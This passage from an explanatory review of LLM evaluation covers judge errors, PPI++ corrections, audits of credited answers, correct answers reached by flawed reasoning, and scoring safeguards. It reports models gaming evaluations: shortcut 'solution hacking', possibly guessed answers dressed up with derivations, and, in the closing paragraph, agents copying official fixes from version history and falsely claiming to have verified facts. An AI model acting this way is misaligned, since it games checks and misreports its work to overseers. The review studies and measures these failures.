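| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's right responses but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with the judge's rates for Qwen gave an accuracy of 24 per cent, when the true figure was 77 per cent. The corrected score was much less accurate than the uncorrected one, and nothing in the interval indicated a problem. Calibrating on each model separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use.

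PPI++ and the simple difference method both belong to a family of methods called prediction-powered inference. PPI++ starts with the accuracy people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it by comparing the scorer's marks on the sample with its marks on the full test. The less the scorer's marks agree with the human ones, the smaller the adjustment. Here PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

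Fiedler's judge had a much harder task than a scorer that compares a final answer with a reference answer, so errors of this size would be unusual in ordinary maths scoring. But the danger remains even with a better judge when two models have close scores. On mathematics questions the models were only 0.3 points apart, and the judge's J was moderate for both, with a difference that could be due to chance. The correction calibrated on Qwen still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

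Fiedler also found cases where the raw comparison was accurate only by luck. On engineering questions, one judge underestimated both models by about the same amount, so the raw gap between them was almost exactly right. A second judge, marking the same responses, overstated the gap by about 8 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found further signs that a judge's error rates depend on the models it is judging. They compared GPT-4o-mini's choices with human votes in contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judge's specificity ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 depending on the opponent. Each estimate used fewer than 50 labelled contests, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

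With labels for 10 per cent of the contests, PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the Rogan–Gladen formula. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, even basic prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the formula when the labelled responses are a random sample of those being tested. An evaluator who can label some of each model's own responses should therefore prefer PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen formula is useful mainly when the labels come from elsewhere, which is also when its assumption of stable error rates is hardest to check. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with a shared calibration becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula once its bias is removed, so using it doesn't avoid this problem.

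### Auditing the credited responses

If accidental credit is the only concern, an evaluator can estimate it without measuring sensitivity or specificity. It is enough to draw a random sample of the responses that the scorer marked correct and have people check whether each one deserved its mark. The share that didn't is an estimate of f, and the corrected accuracy is

t = a(1 − f)

Suppose the observed accuracy is 60 per cent, and a check of 200 credited responses finds 8 accidental cases. Then f, the share of credited responses that are accidental, is 4 per cent, and the corrected accuracy is 57.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for f runs from about 2.0 to 7.7 per cent, so the corrected accuracy is between about 55.4 and 58.8 per cent.

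That interval covers only the error from auditing a sample. The choice of questions adds a further margin of error, about 5 points either way for a score of 60 per cent on a benchmark of 370 questions. On a benchmark that small, people could remove the audit error by checking every credited response. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, had only 267 credited responses on EasyMath.

If an audit of 200 credited responses finds no accidental credit, f could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. For a model that scores 60 per cent, accidental credit could then account for up to about 0.9 points of the score.

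The result applies only to the model whose responses people checked. In the example, a false share of 4 per cent means the scorer credited about 5.7 per cent of wrong responses. If it credited the same percentage of wrong responses from a model with an observed accuracy of 20 per cent, nearly a quarter of that model's credit would be accidental. Its true accuracy would be about 15.2 per cent, whereas reusing the 4 per cent false share would give 19.2 per cent.

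The audit also misses right answers that the scorer rejected, but a second sample can estimate how many there are. If people check 200 rejected responses and find that 32 are right, then 16 per cent of the rejected 40 per cent, or 6.4 points, should be added back. This raises the corrected accuracy from 57.6 to 64 per cent, with an audit error of about 2.6 points either way. In this case the scorer's mistakes lowered the model's score overall, even though some of its credit was accidental.

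## Correct final answers reached by invalid reasoning

Better answer extraction can't remove credit for a response such as "180 has three digits, so 3 hours", because its final answer is right.

The corrections for an accuracy score have the same limit. If people label only final answers, they will label this response correct, and neither the Rogan–Gladen formula nor an audit of credited responses will remove its credit. To catch the invalid reasoning, people have to judge the working as well, which takes longer and leads to more disagreement.

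### How invalid reasoning reaches the right answer

A flawed solution usually leads to a wrong answer, but it sometimes reaches the correct one. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in 680 responses to 170 competition problems. The responses came from Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained by rewarding every correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning. Four annotators identified the flawed solutions with correct answers and sorted the flaws into six types.

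| Type of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | The model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | The model finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Unexplained jump ("Miracle Step") | The model's equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the correct value, x = 73 | 21 |
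| Generalizing from a few cases | The model tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that the rule always holds | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | The model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One response can contain several flaws, so these 131 labels may cover fewer than 131 responses.

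Some invalid solutions reach the correct answer through coincidences that are hard to spot. In one problem, a move reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six moves the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model counted each reflection or shift as a full move, so it undid two moves instead of six. Its solution didn't identify that making the move twice returns any point to where it was, but because of this property, undoing two moves gives the same result as undoing six, and its answer of (−7, −1) was correct.

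Some of the six types are much more serious than others. A student could repair the division by x in one line, but nothing connects −827 to 73. Another model correctly solved the point problem using the fact that the move cancels itself, then wrote one wrong coordinate while checking its answer. Mang and colleagues count that slip as an irrelevant error, although the reasoning that led to the answer was sound. A rate that includes such cases overstates how often an answer lacks support.

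Memory may explain many of the unexplained jumps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and listed its 64 likeliest answers to each problem. Depending on the benchmark, the list contained the correct answer for 33 to 73 per cent of problems. It did so for 83 per cent of the problems with a Miracle Step and 63 per cent of those with other flaws. This difference would be expected if the model had seen the answers in training but couldn't derive them. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. A list of 64 answers may also include the correct one without the model having memorized it. For a problem whose answer was 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810.

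### Measurements from 2022 to 2025

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the 2022 paper on Google's Minerva models, reports an early manual check of the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH problems at five levels of difficulty. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with incomplete or incorrect reasoning was below 5 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 5. The average was 8 per cent, weighted by how often the model was right at each level, so the easier problems dominate it. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 20 correct answers per level. If that was the sample size, the 30 per cent represents six solutions and has a 95 per cent interval of about 15 to 52 per cent.

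Repeated sampling made the problem worse. The same model reached the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5 per cent of problems (its pass@256). The paper examined problems that the model got wrong by majority vote but passed because of a single correct answer among the 256. It estimated that about 30 per cent of those answers were unsupported, and that pass@256 would be above 68 per cent without such answers.

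Correct answers are more suspect when they are rare, because there are few sound solutions to outnumber the lucky ones. Accidental mentions make up more of a weak model's credit for the same reason. If a model solves a hard problem soundly on 0.5 per cent of attempts and reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning on another 0.5 per cent, half of its correct answers come from invalid reasoning.

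*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* took up to 256 attempts per problem from Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models, used a second model to choose among them, and had people check the reasoning behind the chosen answers. More attempts generally raised both automatic and human-checked accuracy, but the gap between the two remained. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was higher on harder benchmarks. It was also higher when a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, a rule that raised automatic accuracy far more than human-checked accuracy.

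A larger model didn't necessarily reason more soundly. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics had a lower share of correct answers with flawed reasoning than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps more often. In one response, the Llama model listed seven steps with headings, such as simplifying a formula it had never written down. It did no calculation but gave the correct answer, 245. It may have remembered the answer, or this may have been one lucky attempt out of many.

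The annotators in that study could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, which should have excluded most of what Mang and colleagues call irrelevant errors. But the rule is hard to apply consistently. One published example of a flawed solution calculates a sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, although the problem needs only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. Rates from studies with different annotators and rules are therefore only roughly comparable.

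These findings bear on the dispute over whether training models with rewards for correct answers gives them new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained this way do better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models catch up when both get many attempts. One explanation is that the training adds no new ability and only makes existing solutions more frequent. Another is that the base models get more credit for lucky answers as the number of attempts grows, a risk the paper mentions for mathematics.

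Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tested the second reading with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a model's written reasoning. An attempt counts only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. The estimate works like the usual one for pass@k, but D counts only the attempts, out of G, that meet this standard:

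CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K from G − D) / (ways to choose K from G)

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, and 4 reach the right answer but only 1 of those also has valid reasoning. Then pass@16 is 69 per cent and CoT-Pass@16 is 25 per cent.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model scored higher than its base model on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics questions. This is good evidence that luck inflated the base model's pass@K on AIME. It doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers only one pair of models, and an 8-billion-parameter model judged their reasoning.

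Judging errors accumulate over attempts, as accidental mentions do. If the judge occasionally approves bad reasoning, a problem with many correct answers reached by luck will eventually pass. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each response several times and reported results under three rules, the strictest of which required the judge to approve the response every time. That reduces random mistakes but doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake each time.

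*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, a measure that needs no judge. It is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's attempts reach the correct answer. With τ at 0.5, a model gets no credit for a problem it answers correctly once in a thousand attempts. This excludes rare lucky answers, but a model still gets credit for any mistake that reliably produces the right answer. The digit-counting method would pass if the model used it every time, and so would a memorized answer.

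Mang and colleagues gave the model trained only on final answers 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It solved 57.9 per cent of the problems when only the final answer was checked, and 26.7 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to approve the reasoning. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because an AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 independent blind guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time.

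They then trained the same base model with a different reward, a mark out of ten for how well the whole solution met criteria written for that problem. The two scores rose to 83.9 and 62.6 per cent. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer solutions give more opportunities for mistakes. Gemini had also written the criteria and supplied the marks used to train the scoring model, so the reward and the test were related. Human checks found no sign that Gemini favored the new model.

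Stronger models also reach correct answers by flawed reasoning, though it is hard to say how often. Mang and colleagues gave four of them 32 problems that the small model had only ever answered correctly by flawed reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The problems were chosen because they are prone to bad solutions, so the rates would be lower on an ordinary test. Also, o4-mini tended to omit steps, which made its solutions hard to judge.

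### Shortcuts on hard science problems

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement, which covers physics and chemistry as well as mathematics. It examines 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems from science olympiads and similar contests, a physics benchmark, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions by experts.

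They use the term "solution hacking" for a correct answer that the model reaches by replacing an essential step with a shortcut. Three tests decide whether a solution qualifies:

1. The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test.
2. It avoids the ability being tested, as opposed to using that ability in an unexpected way.
3. The reasoning doesn't establish the answer independently and shows at most that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

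Trying a candidate answer and checking it can be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. In two chemistry problems, a model had to identify a salt. In the first, it derived an equation linking the masses of the salt's two parts, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude other metals, which is sound reasoning. In the second, it recalled thallium sulfate and checked that the compound is 81 per cent thallium by mass. It had no grounds for excluding thallium carbonate (87 per cent) or thallium nitrate (77 per cent) because it never calculated their figures.

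To apply the tests at scale, Ren and colleagues built a detector from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. Each model reads the problem and the solution without seeing the reference answer, and the detector marks the solution as a shortcut if at least two models vote that it is one. No model judges its own work, so when one of the three wrote the solution, both of the others must vote that it is a shortcut.

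Derivation-adjusted accuracy is the share of all responses that have a correct final answer and that the detector doesn't flag. It equals observed accuracy times the unflagged share of credited answers. For GPT-5.5, this is 0.481 × 0.79, or 38.0 per cent. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Observed accuracy | Credited answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
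| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

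After the adjustment, GPT-5.5 drops from first to third and Gemini rises from fifth to second. But Gemini has an advantage, because flagging its solutions takes a unanimous vote of two judges, while flagging GPT-5.5's takes only two votes out of three. This difference in rules could easily account for the 2.4-point gap between their adjusted scores.

The top of the range, GPT-4.1's 44.1 per cent, is also uncertain. The model had only 30 to 35 credited answers among roughly 320 solutions, so the margin of error is about 16 points either way.

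Some credited answers may be incorrect, because the scorer accepted any number within 5 per cent of the reference answer. This tolerance suits measured quantities in physics, but in a counting problem with the answer 200, the scorer would also accept 205. Derivation-adjusted accuracy still counts such an answer as correct unless the detector flags the method.

Shortcuts were much rarer on easy problems. The detector flagged 2.2 per cent of 603 solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 per cent of solutions to contest problems and 37.4 per cent of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These shares include solutions with wrong answers, so they don't directly measure undeserved credit. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the rate, which was only 16 per cent on PHYBench, a benchmark of hard physics problems whose answers are formulas. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the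 name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula.

### What happens when a prompt forbids shortcuts

If a model takes shortcuts only for convenience, telling it not to take them should produce more proper derivations. Ren and colleagues tested this with the three models from the detector and four versions of an instruction. One lists forbidden shortcuts. A second requires proof that the answer is the only possible one. A third explains the grading rule but allows exhaustive search where the problem calls for it. The fourth and strictest requires the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four let the model say that it can't solve the problem rigorously.

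| Instruction | Observed accuracy (%) | Derivation-adjusted accuracy (%) | Difference (points) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 34.7 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 3.5 | 13.2 |
| Proof of the only answer | 37.6 | 34.1 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Grading rule explained | 39.8 | 35.1 | 4.7 | 13.1 |
| Method named in advance | 33.3 | 31.3 | 2.0 | 22.5 |

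Under the first three instructions, observed accuracy fell by 1.7 to 3.9 points while derivation-adjusted accuracy barely changed. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts. The list of forbidden shortcuts halved the flagged credit without measurably reducing the number of sound solutions.

The strictest instruction lowered observed accuracy by 8.2 points, but this drop is harder to interpret because 3.4 of those points came from answers that the detector would have accepted. Some models evidently gave up on problems they could solve. In physics, where there was little flagged credit to remove, derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7 to 20.9 per cent.

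Other results suggest that models sometimes take shortcuts on problems they could solve without them. On contest mathematics, requiring a proof raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent. However, the detector checks only what the model writes, so the experiment can't rule out that models guessed some answers and then wrote plausible derivations for them, which would also raise the score.

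### The dispute over search

Ren and colleagues' main example is open to challenge. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the search replaces the intended number theory and the check shows only that the candidate matches the given product.

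Matching the product is enough in this problem because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorization, so no other six primes could have that product. The model didn't use the method the problem was written to test, which may be a fair objection in a mathematics exam. But its reasoning does establish the answer, so the solution doesn't meet the third test for a shortcut.

A solution can be judged by whether its reasoning is valid or by whether it shows a particular skill. An unsupported correct answer fails the first standard. The primes solution meets the first and arguably fails the second, but derivation-adjusted accuracy still excludes it. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers should care mainly about validity. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do number theory without a search has reason to apply the second standard, but then needs to know what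 the problem's author intended.

This dispute probably affects a minority of cases. Numerical search and enumeration make up about 16 per cent of the flagged solutions in mathematics, 2 per cent in physics and 6 per cent in chemistry. More often, the model stated a formula without deriving it, or proposed an answer from memory and checked it only partly. In one such case, it wrote that the longest tour of evenly spaced points on a circle "is known to be" a certain formula, tested three small cases and substituted the number in the question, which few mathematicians would accept as a solution. The percentages are approximate because the detector does not reliably identify the type of shortcut.

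### Testing the claim that the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as conservative lower bounds, because the detector missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported when they compared it with human experts. It found 63 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts had confirmed, and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the experts considered clean. It therefore flagged 95 solutions in all, 8 fewer than the experts.

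That comparison holds only for a sample with a similar share of shortcuts. The detector caught 61.2 per cent of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 16.8 per cent of other solutions. If both rates held everywhere, its errors would cancel out only where about 30 per cent of solutions were shortcuts, and below that it would over-count. It would flag 21 per cent of solutions if 10 per cent were shortcuts, and 16.8 per cent if none were. Most of the flagged shares of credited answers in the table are below 30 per cent.

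But the error rates from the experts' sample don't hold everywhere. On the textbook problems, a false-alarm rate of 16.8 per cent would have produced about 100 flags among 603 solutions, even if none used shortcuts, but the detector flagged only 13. Gemini's 8.2 per cent and Kimi's 11.0 per cent are also below 16.8 per cent, the supposed minimum. The detector must make fewer false alarms on some material than on the experts' sample, so we can't tell from that sample whether a given model's rate is too high or too low.

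The way Ren and colleagues chose their sample raised the detector's measured false-alarm rate. They sent 300 solutions to experts and deliberately included a high share, 107, that an earlier version of the detector had flagged. The experts cleared about 40 of those, so clean solutions that look suspicious were over-represented.

A second calculation avoids this problem and partly supports the claim. It is based on how often the experts agreed with the earlier detector. They confirmed shortcuts in 62.6 per cent of the solutions it had flagged and found them in 20.7 per cent of those it had not. Ren and colleagues applied the corresponding rates for each subject to all solutions by the three models in the sample. This raised the estimated share of solutions with shortcuts from 31 to about 37 per cent in mathematics, from 13 to 22 in physics and from 21 to 38 in chemistry.

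The detector probably under-counted for those three models on hard problems, but the result doesn't extend to the other eight. The experts labelled only solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which are flagged only when both judges agree. The three-judge rule used for the other models flags more solutions, both rightly and wrongly. The calculation also includes both correct and wrong answers, whereas the range of 8.2 to 44.1 per cent covers only credited ones. Those figures are better read as rough estimates than as minimums.

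The human labels are also uncertain. Only one expert judged each solution, so there is no measure of how often two experts would disagree. The AI judges disagreed on one set of 300 solutions, where Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26 per cent and GPT-5.2 flagged 46 per cent.

### Judges misled by a correct answer

Most of these measurements rely on a model to judge reasoning, and a correct final answer can bias its judgement. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with mathematics solutions that had correct final answers but planted flaws. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and a model passed an item if it gave the flawed solution less than full marks.

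GPT-5 caught the flawed reasoning in 51.6 per cent of cases and the older o1 in 25.2 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 83.4 per cent. Each model solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems, so none of them lacked the mathematics. They also graded well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong, with every model giving full marks to at least 90.5 per cent of the sound solutions and marking down at least 97.4 per cent of the wrong ones.

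In one item, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution gives the number of trucks as 20, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, treating the jargon as harmless and crediting the solution with an equation it doesn't contain. The grade is more lenient than absurd, because the solution does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60. Some other planted flaws are also debatable. A teacher might forgive a missing step that any reader could fill in, and models overlooked missing steps more consistently than any other flaw.

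People were less affected. A group of 195 adults caught 74.5 per cent of the flaws and solved 80.8 per cent of the problems, though they did little better than chance on missing steps. They were also harsher graders, marking down about 17 per cent of the sound solutions. Their problems came from the easier of the main sources, so their score isn't directly comparable with the models'. The gap within each group is more telling. People were only 6 points worse at catching flaws than at solving problems, while GPT-5 was more than 40 points worse.

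To test whether the correct answer caused the leniency, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had approved and added 1 to the final answer. With the reasoning unchanged, the models reversed their verdict in 50.5 to 87.3 per cent of cases. Replacing only a model's internal representation of the answer reversed the verdict in 52.2 to 85.6 per cent of cases.

A reversal alone doesn't prove that the judge noticed the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection anyway. But in their written reasoning, the judges also overlooked or excused the planted flaw less often after the internal replacement, and criticized it more. The correct answer had apparently made them more lenient towards the bad reasoning. This part of the evidence is weaker, because another model classified the written judgements and agreed with human labels only 74 per cent of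 the time.

Hiding the reference answer from a judge, as Ren and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this bias. The judges in Sun and colleagues' study often worked out the answer themselves and then confirmed that the solution matched it. For the same reason, a detector may miss more shortcuts among credited answers than among wrong ones, which would make Ren and colleagues' figures for credited answers too low. But natural flaws may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones, so the miss rates from one study can't be applied to the other. Sun and colleagues also found similar failures in models trained specifically to check each step.

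## Preventing, measuring and reporting accidental matches

Accidental mentions are much easier to prevent than unsupported correct answers. An evaluator can avoid most accidental mentions by telling the model where to write its final answer and scoring only what it writes there.

### One marked final answer

Nordfors (2026) used a prompt of this kind to check the ratings from *The Metanym Game*, a benchmark in which language models invent analogies and grade one another's work. Nordfors gave the same twelve models GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and told them to end with a line containing only "Answer:" and a letter.

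For the driving question, the last line could be "Answer:" followed by a number of hours. A scorer that reads only this line can't credit a 3 in an earlier step, a heading or a rejected answer. It should also reject a line with two values, such as "3 or 0.05", or with the wrong unit. If the line is missing, the evaluator should record that the response has no final answer. Searching the whole response instead would again allow accidental matches for models that ignore the format.

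The token limit must also be high enough for the model to reach its last line. Nordfors first limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 198 responses had no readable answer. With those counted as wrong, the model scored 41.4 per cent. Nordfors then repeated only those 103 questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which raised the score to 80.8 per cent. The repeats probably didn't favor the model, because 87 per cent of the answers they produced were right, compared with 86 per cent of the readable answers in the first round.

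Thirteen responses still had no readable answer. Nordfors counted them as wrong, but leaving them out would have raised the score to 86.5 per cent. How evaluators treat missing answers can therefore affect the score more than accidental credit does, so they should publish the number of missing answers with the score.

### Screening the problems

Before testing any model, an evaluator can also flag problems whose answer matches a number in the question or an intermediate value, as Karki and colleagues did for EasyMath. Rewriting a flagged problem to remove the match is usually better than deleting it. If Tom has 6 apples, buys 4 and gives away 3 instead of 4, the answer changes from 6 to 7, which is neither in the question nor an intermediate value. If the cook buys 5 eggs instead of 6, the answer changes from 12 to 11, which no earlier step produces. Both problems still test the same skills.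 Choosing answers above 20 where possible would also avoid many matches with step numbers and coefficients.

Some problems can't be fixed this way. A problem like "Simplify x⁵/x²" contains an expression equal to its answer whatever the exponents are, and a multiple-choice question has to include the correct option.

Screening also has little effect on correct answers that a model reaches and then abandons. In the fuller formula for accidental mentions, removing every match with the question or the intermediate steps lowers the rate for ordinary working from 6.4 to 1 per cent. But the rate falls only from 31 to 27 per cent if the model also reaches and abandons the right answer in 26 per cent of its wrong responses, as in the MATH-500 experiment by Lotfi and colleagues. Evaluations of reasoning models therefore need a marked final answer even when the benchmark is well screened.

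### Repeated tries and changed numbers

Requiring a model to answer the same problem correctly several times in a row removes nearly all accidental credit that is due to chance. If each wrong response independently has a 4.19 per cent chance of receiving credit, the probability that four wrong responses to one problem all receive it is about three in a million.

When the coincidence is in the problem itself, as with Tom's apples, changing the numbers helps but repeating the evaluation doesn't. If Tom has 9 apples, buys 5 and gives away 2, the answer is 12. A response that restates the question and concludes 14 doesn't contain 12, so it gets no accidental credit.

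Changing the numbers in a problem also exposes some correct answers that weren't reached by valid reasoning. For example, counting the digits in the distance gives 3 hours for any three-digit distance, but travelling 240 miles at 60 miles per hour takes 4 hours. A faulty method will still pass if it gives the right answer for every version of the problem.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combines repeated tries with variants of each question. The benchmark has 544 text and image prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The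 answer is 4, so a model that guessed at random between 3, 4 and 5 would be right a third of the time on one try, but would be right on all four of four tries only once in 81 times.

The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of prompts on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

This drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to lucky answers, because a model that solves problems soundly but slips independently on 3 per cent of tries will get four in a row right only 88.5 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose original questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, which favors questions that models get right inconsistently. Across the 18 models they tested, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, and a model that sometimes misreads a picture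 may still have counted properly when its answer was right. The consistent score is useful for judging reliability, but it isn't an accuracy score with the accidental credit removed.

### Scoring the same responses twice

To measure accidental mentions in existing responses, an evaluator can score them with a strict rule and a lenient one. The strict rule credits a response only if its marked final answer equals the reference answer, while the lenient rule credits any response that contains the reference answer. A response that passes only the lenient rule contains either an accidental mention or a right answer in an unexpected format, and a person has to read it to find out which.

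True accuracy lies between the strict and lenient scores if the strict rule rejects at least as many right answers as it accepts wrong ones, and the lenient rule accepts at least as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones. This is always the case when the strict rule never accepts a wrong answer and the lenient rule never rejects a right one.

The lenient score can be lower than true accuracy. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 problems but writes 30 of the answers in words, so a search for digits misses them. If the lenient rule accidentally credits 10 of the 100 wrong responses, it credits 880 in all, for a score of 88 per cent when true accuracy is 90 per cent. If the standard also requires valid reasoning, true accuracy can be lower than even the strict score, because both rules credit correct answers that lack it.

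Nordfors rescored the GPQA responses with a rule that counted only an explicit answer at the end. Nine of the twelve models kept the same score. The table gives the other three models' scores in per cent.

| Model | Original score | Strict score | Responses that lost credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.81 | 77.27 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.22 | 70.71 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.13 | 60.10 | 6 |

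These losses of 1.5 to 3.5 points change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5, at 78.79 per cent, moves ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro into first place, and GPT-4.1, at 61.62 per cent, moves ahead of its smaller version. The losses make little difference to Nordfors's conclusion that GPQA scores closely track ratings from the Metanym Game, because the correlation fell only from 0.982 to 0.972.

Some of the 16 responses that lost credit probably deserved it. Nordfors ran a second extraction program, written independently of the first, and identified 6 questionable credits for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all for responses that did not end by stating an answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, the second program's verdicts all matched the original ones, so the six responses that lost credit may have given the right answer in another format. The answers were letters, so the same rules could produce a different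 gap on numerical problems.

If there are too many disagreements to read, an evaluator can start with the most suspicious. In *Probing Memes in LLMs*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a "surprise" score for each problem, which is high when strong models fail a problem that most models solve, or when weak models solve one that most fail. They don't use it to look for accidental credit, but it is sensible to check a weak model's success on a hard problem first. Checking suspicious cases can uncover faults in a scorer, but estimating how often those faults occur requires a random sample.

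### Audits that check only one kind of error

Some audits read only the responses that a scorer rejected. Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, tested a way of changing a model's style by altering its internal states, and used 50 GSM8K problems to check that the model could still do mathematics. A script discarded the reasoning trace and searched the rest of the response for a final answer in one of three formats. Deng's protocol then called for a manual check of every response marked wrong, with three possible outcomes:

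- **Extraction bug:** the response clearly gives the right answer, but the script missed it.
- **Loop truncation:** the model reached the limit of 8,000 tokens without giving a final answer.
- **Genuine computation error:** the response gives a clear final answer, but it is wrong.

The manual check changed answers from wrong to correct only where an extraction bug had caused the wrong mark. The unaltered model had 6 extraction bugs, 3 truncated responses and 1 genuine error, so its score rose from 40 to 46 out of 50. The version with Deng's full method had 5 extraction bugs and 1 genuine error, so its score rose from 44 to 49. Without the manual check, the scores would have been 12 and 10 percentage points too low.

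This kind of audit cannot lower a score, because it doesn't check the responses marked correct for undeserved credit. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, has the same limit. Its manual check of answers initially marked incorrect found three valid alternatives from each of two GPT-5.6 models and one from the best human participant.

Deng also checked whether unsuccessful responses had the right answer in their traces. A trace passed if the reference answer appeared at least three times. Across the six versions of the model that still worked properly, only 1 of 17 traces passed. That is far below the 26 per cent that Lotfi and colleagues found for a smaller model on harder problems, but Deng's test misses answers that appear only once or twice. It can also pass a trace by accident. In the driving problem, a trace containing "Step 3", "3 hours" and "3 ÷ 60" would pass.

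In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined only attempts that passed, 3,810 in all, at tasks such as repairing software. They call a pass "unearned" if the attempt doesn't reflect the ability the task is meant to test, and also a "violation" if there is evidence that the model deliberately exploited a flaw to get credit. Copying the official repair from a project's version history is a violation. One model claimed to have verified facts that weren't in the page it had retrieved. The researchers labelled that pass unearned but not a violation, because they couldn't establish that the model made the false claims to exploit a weakness in the grading.

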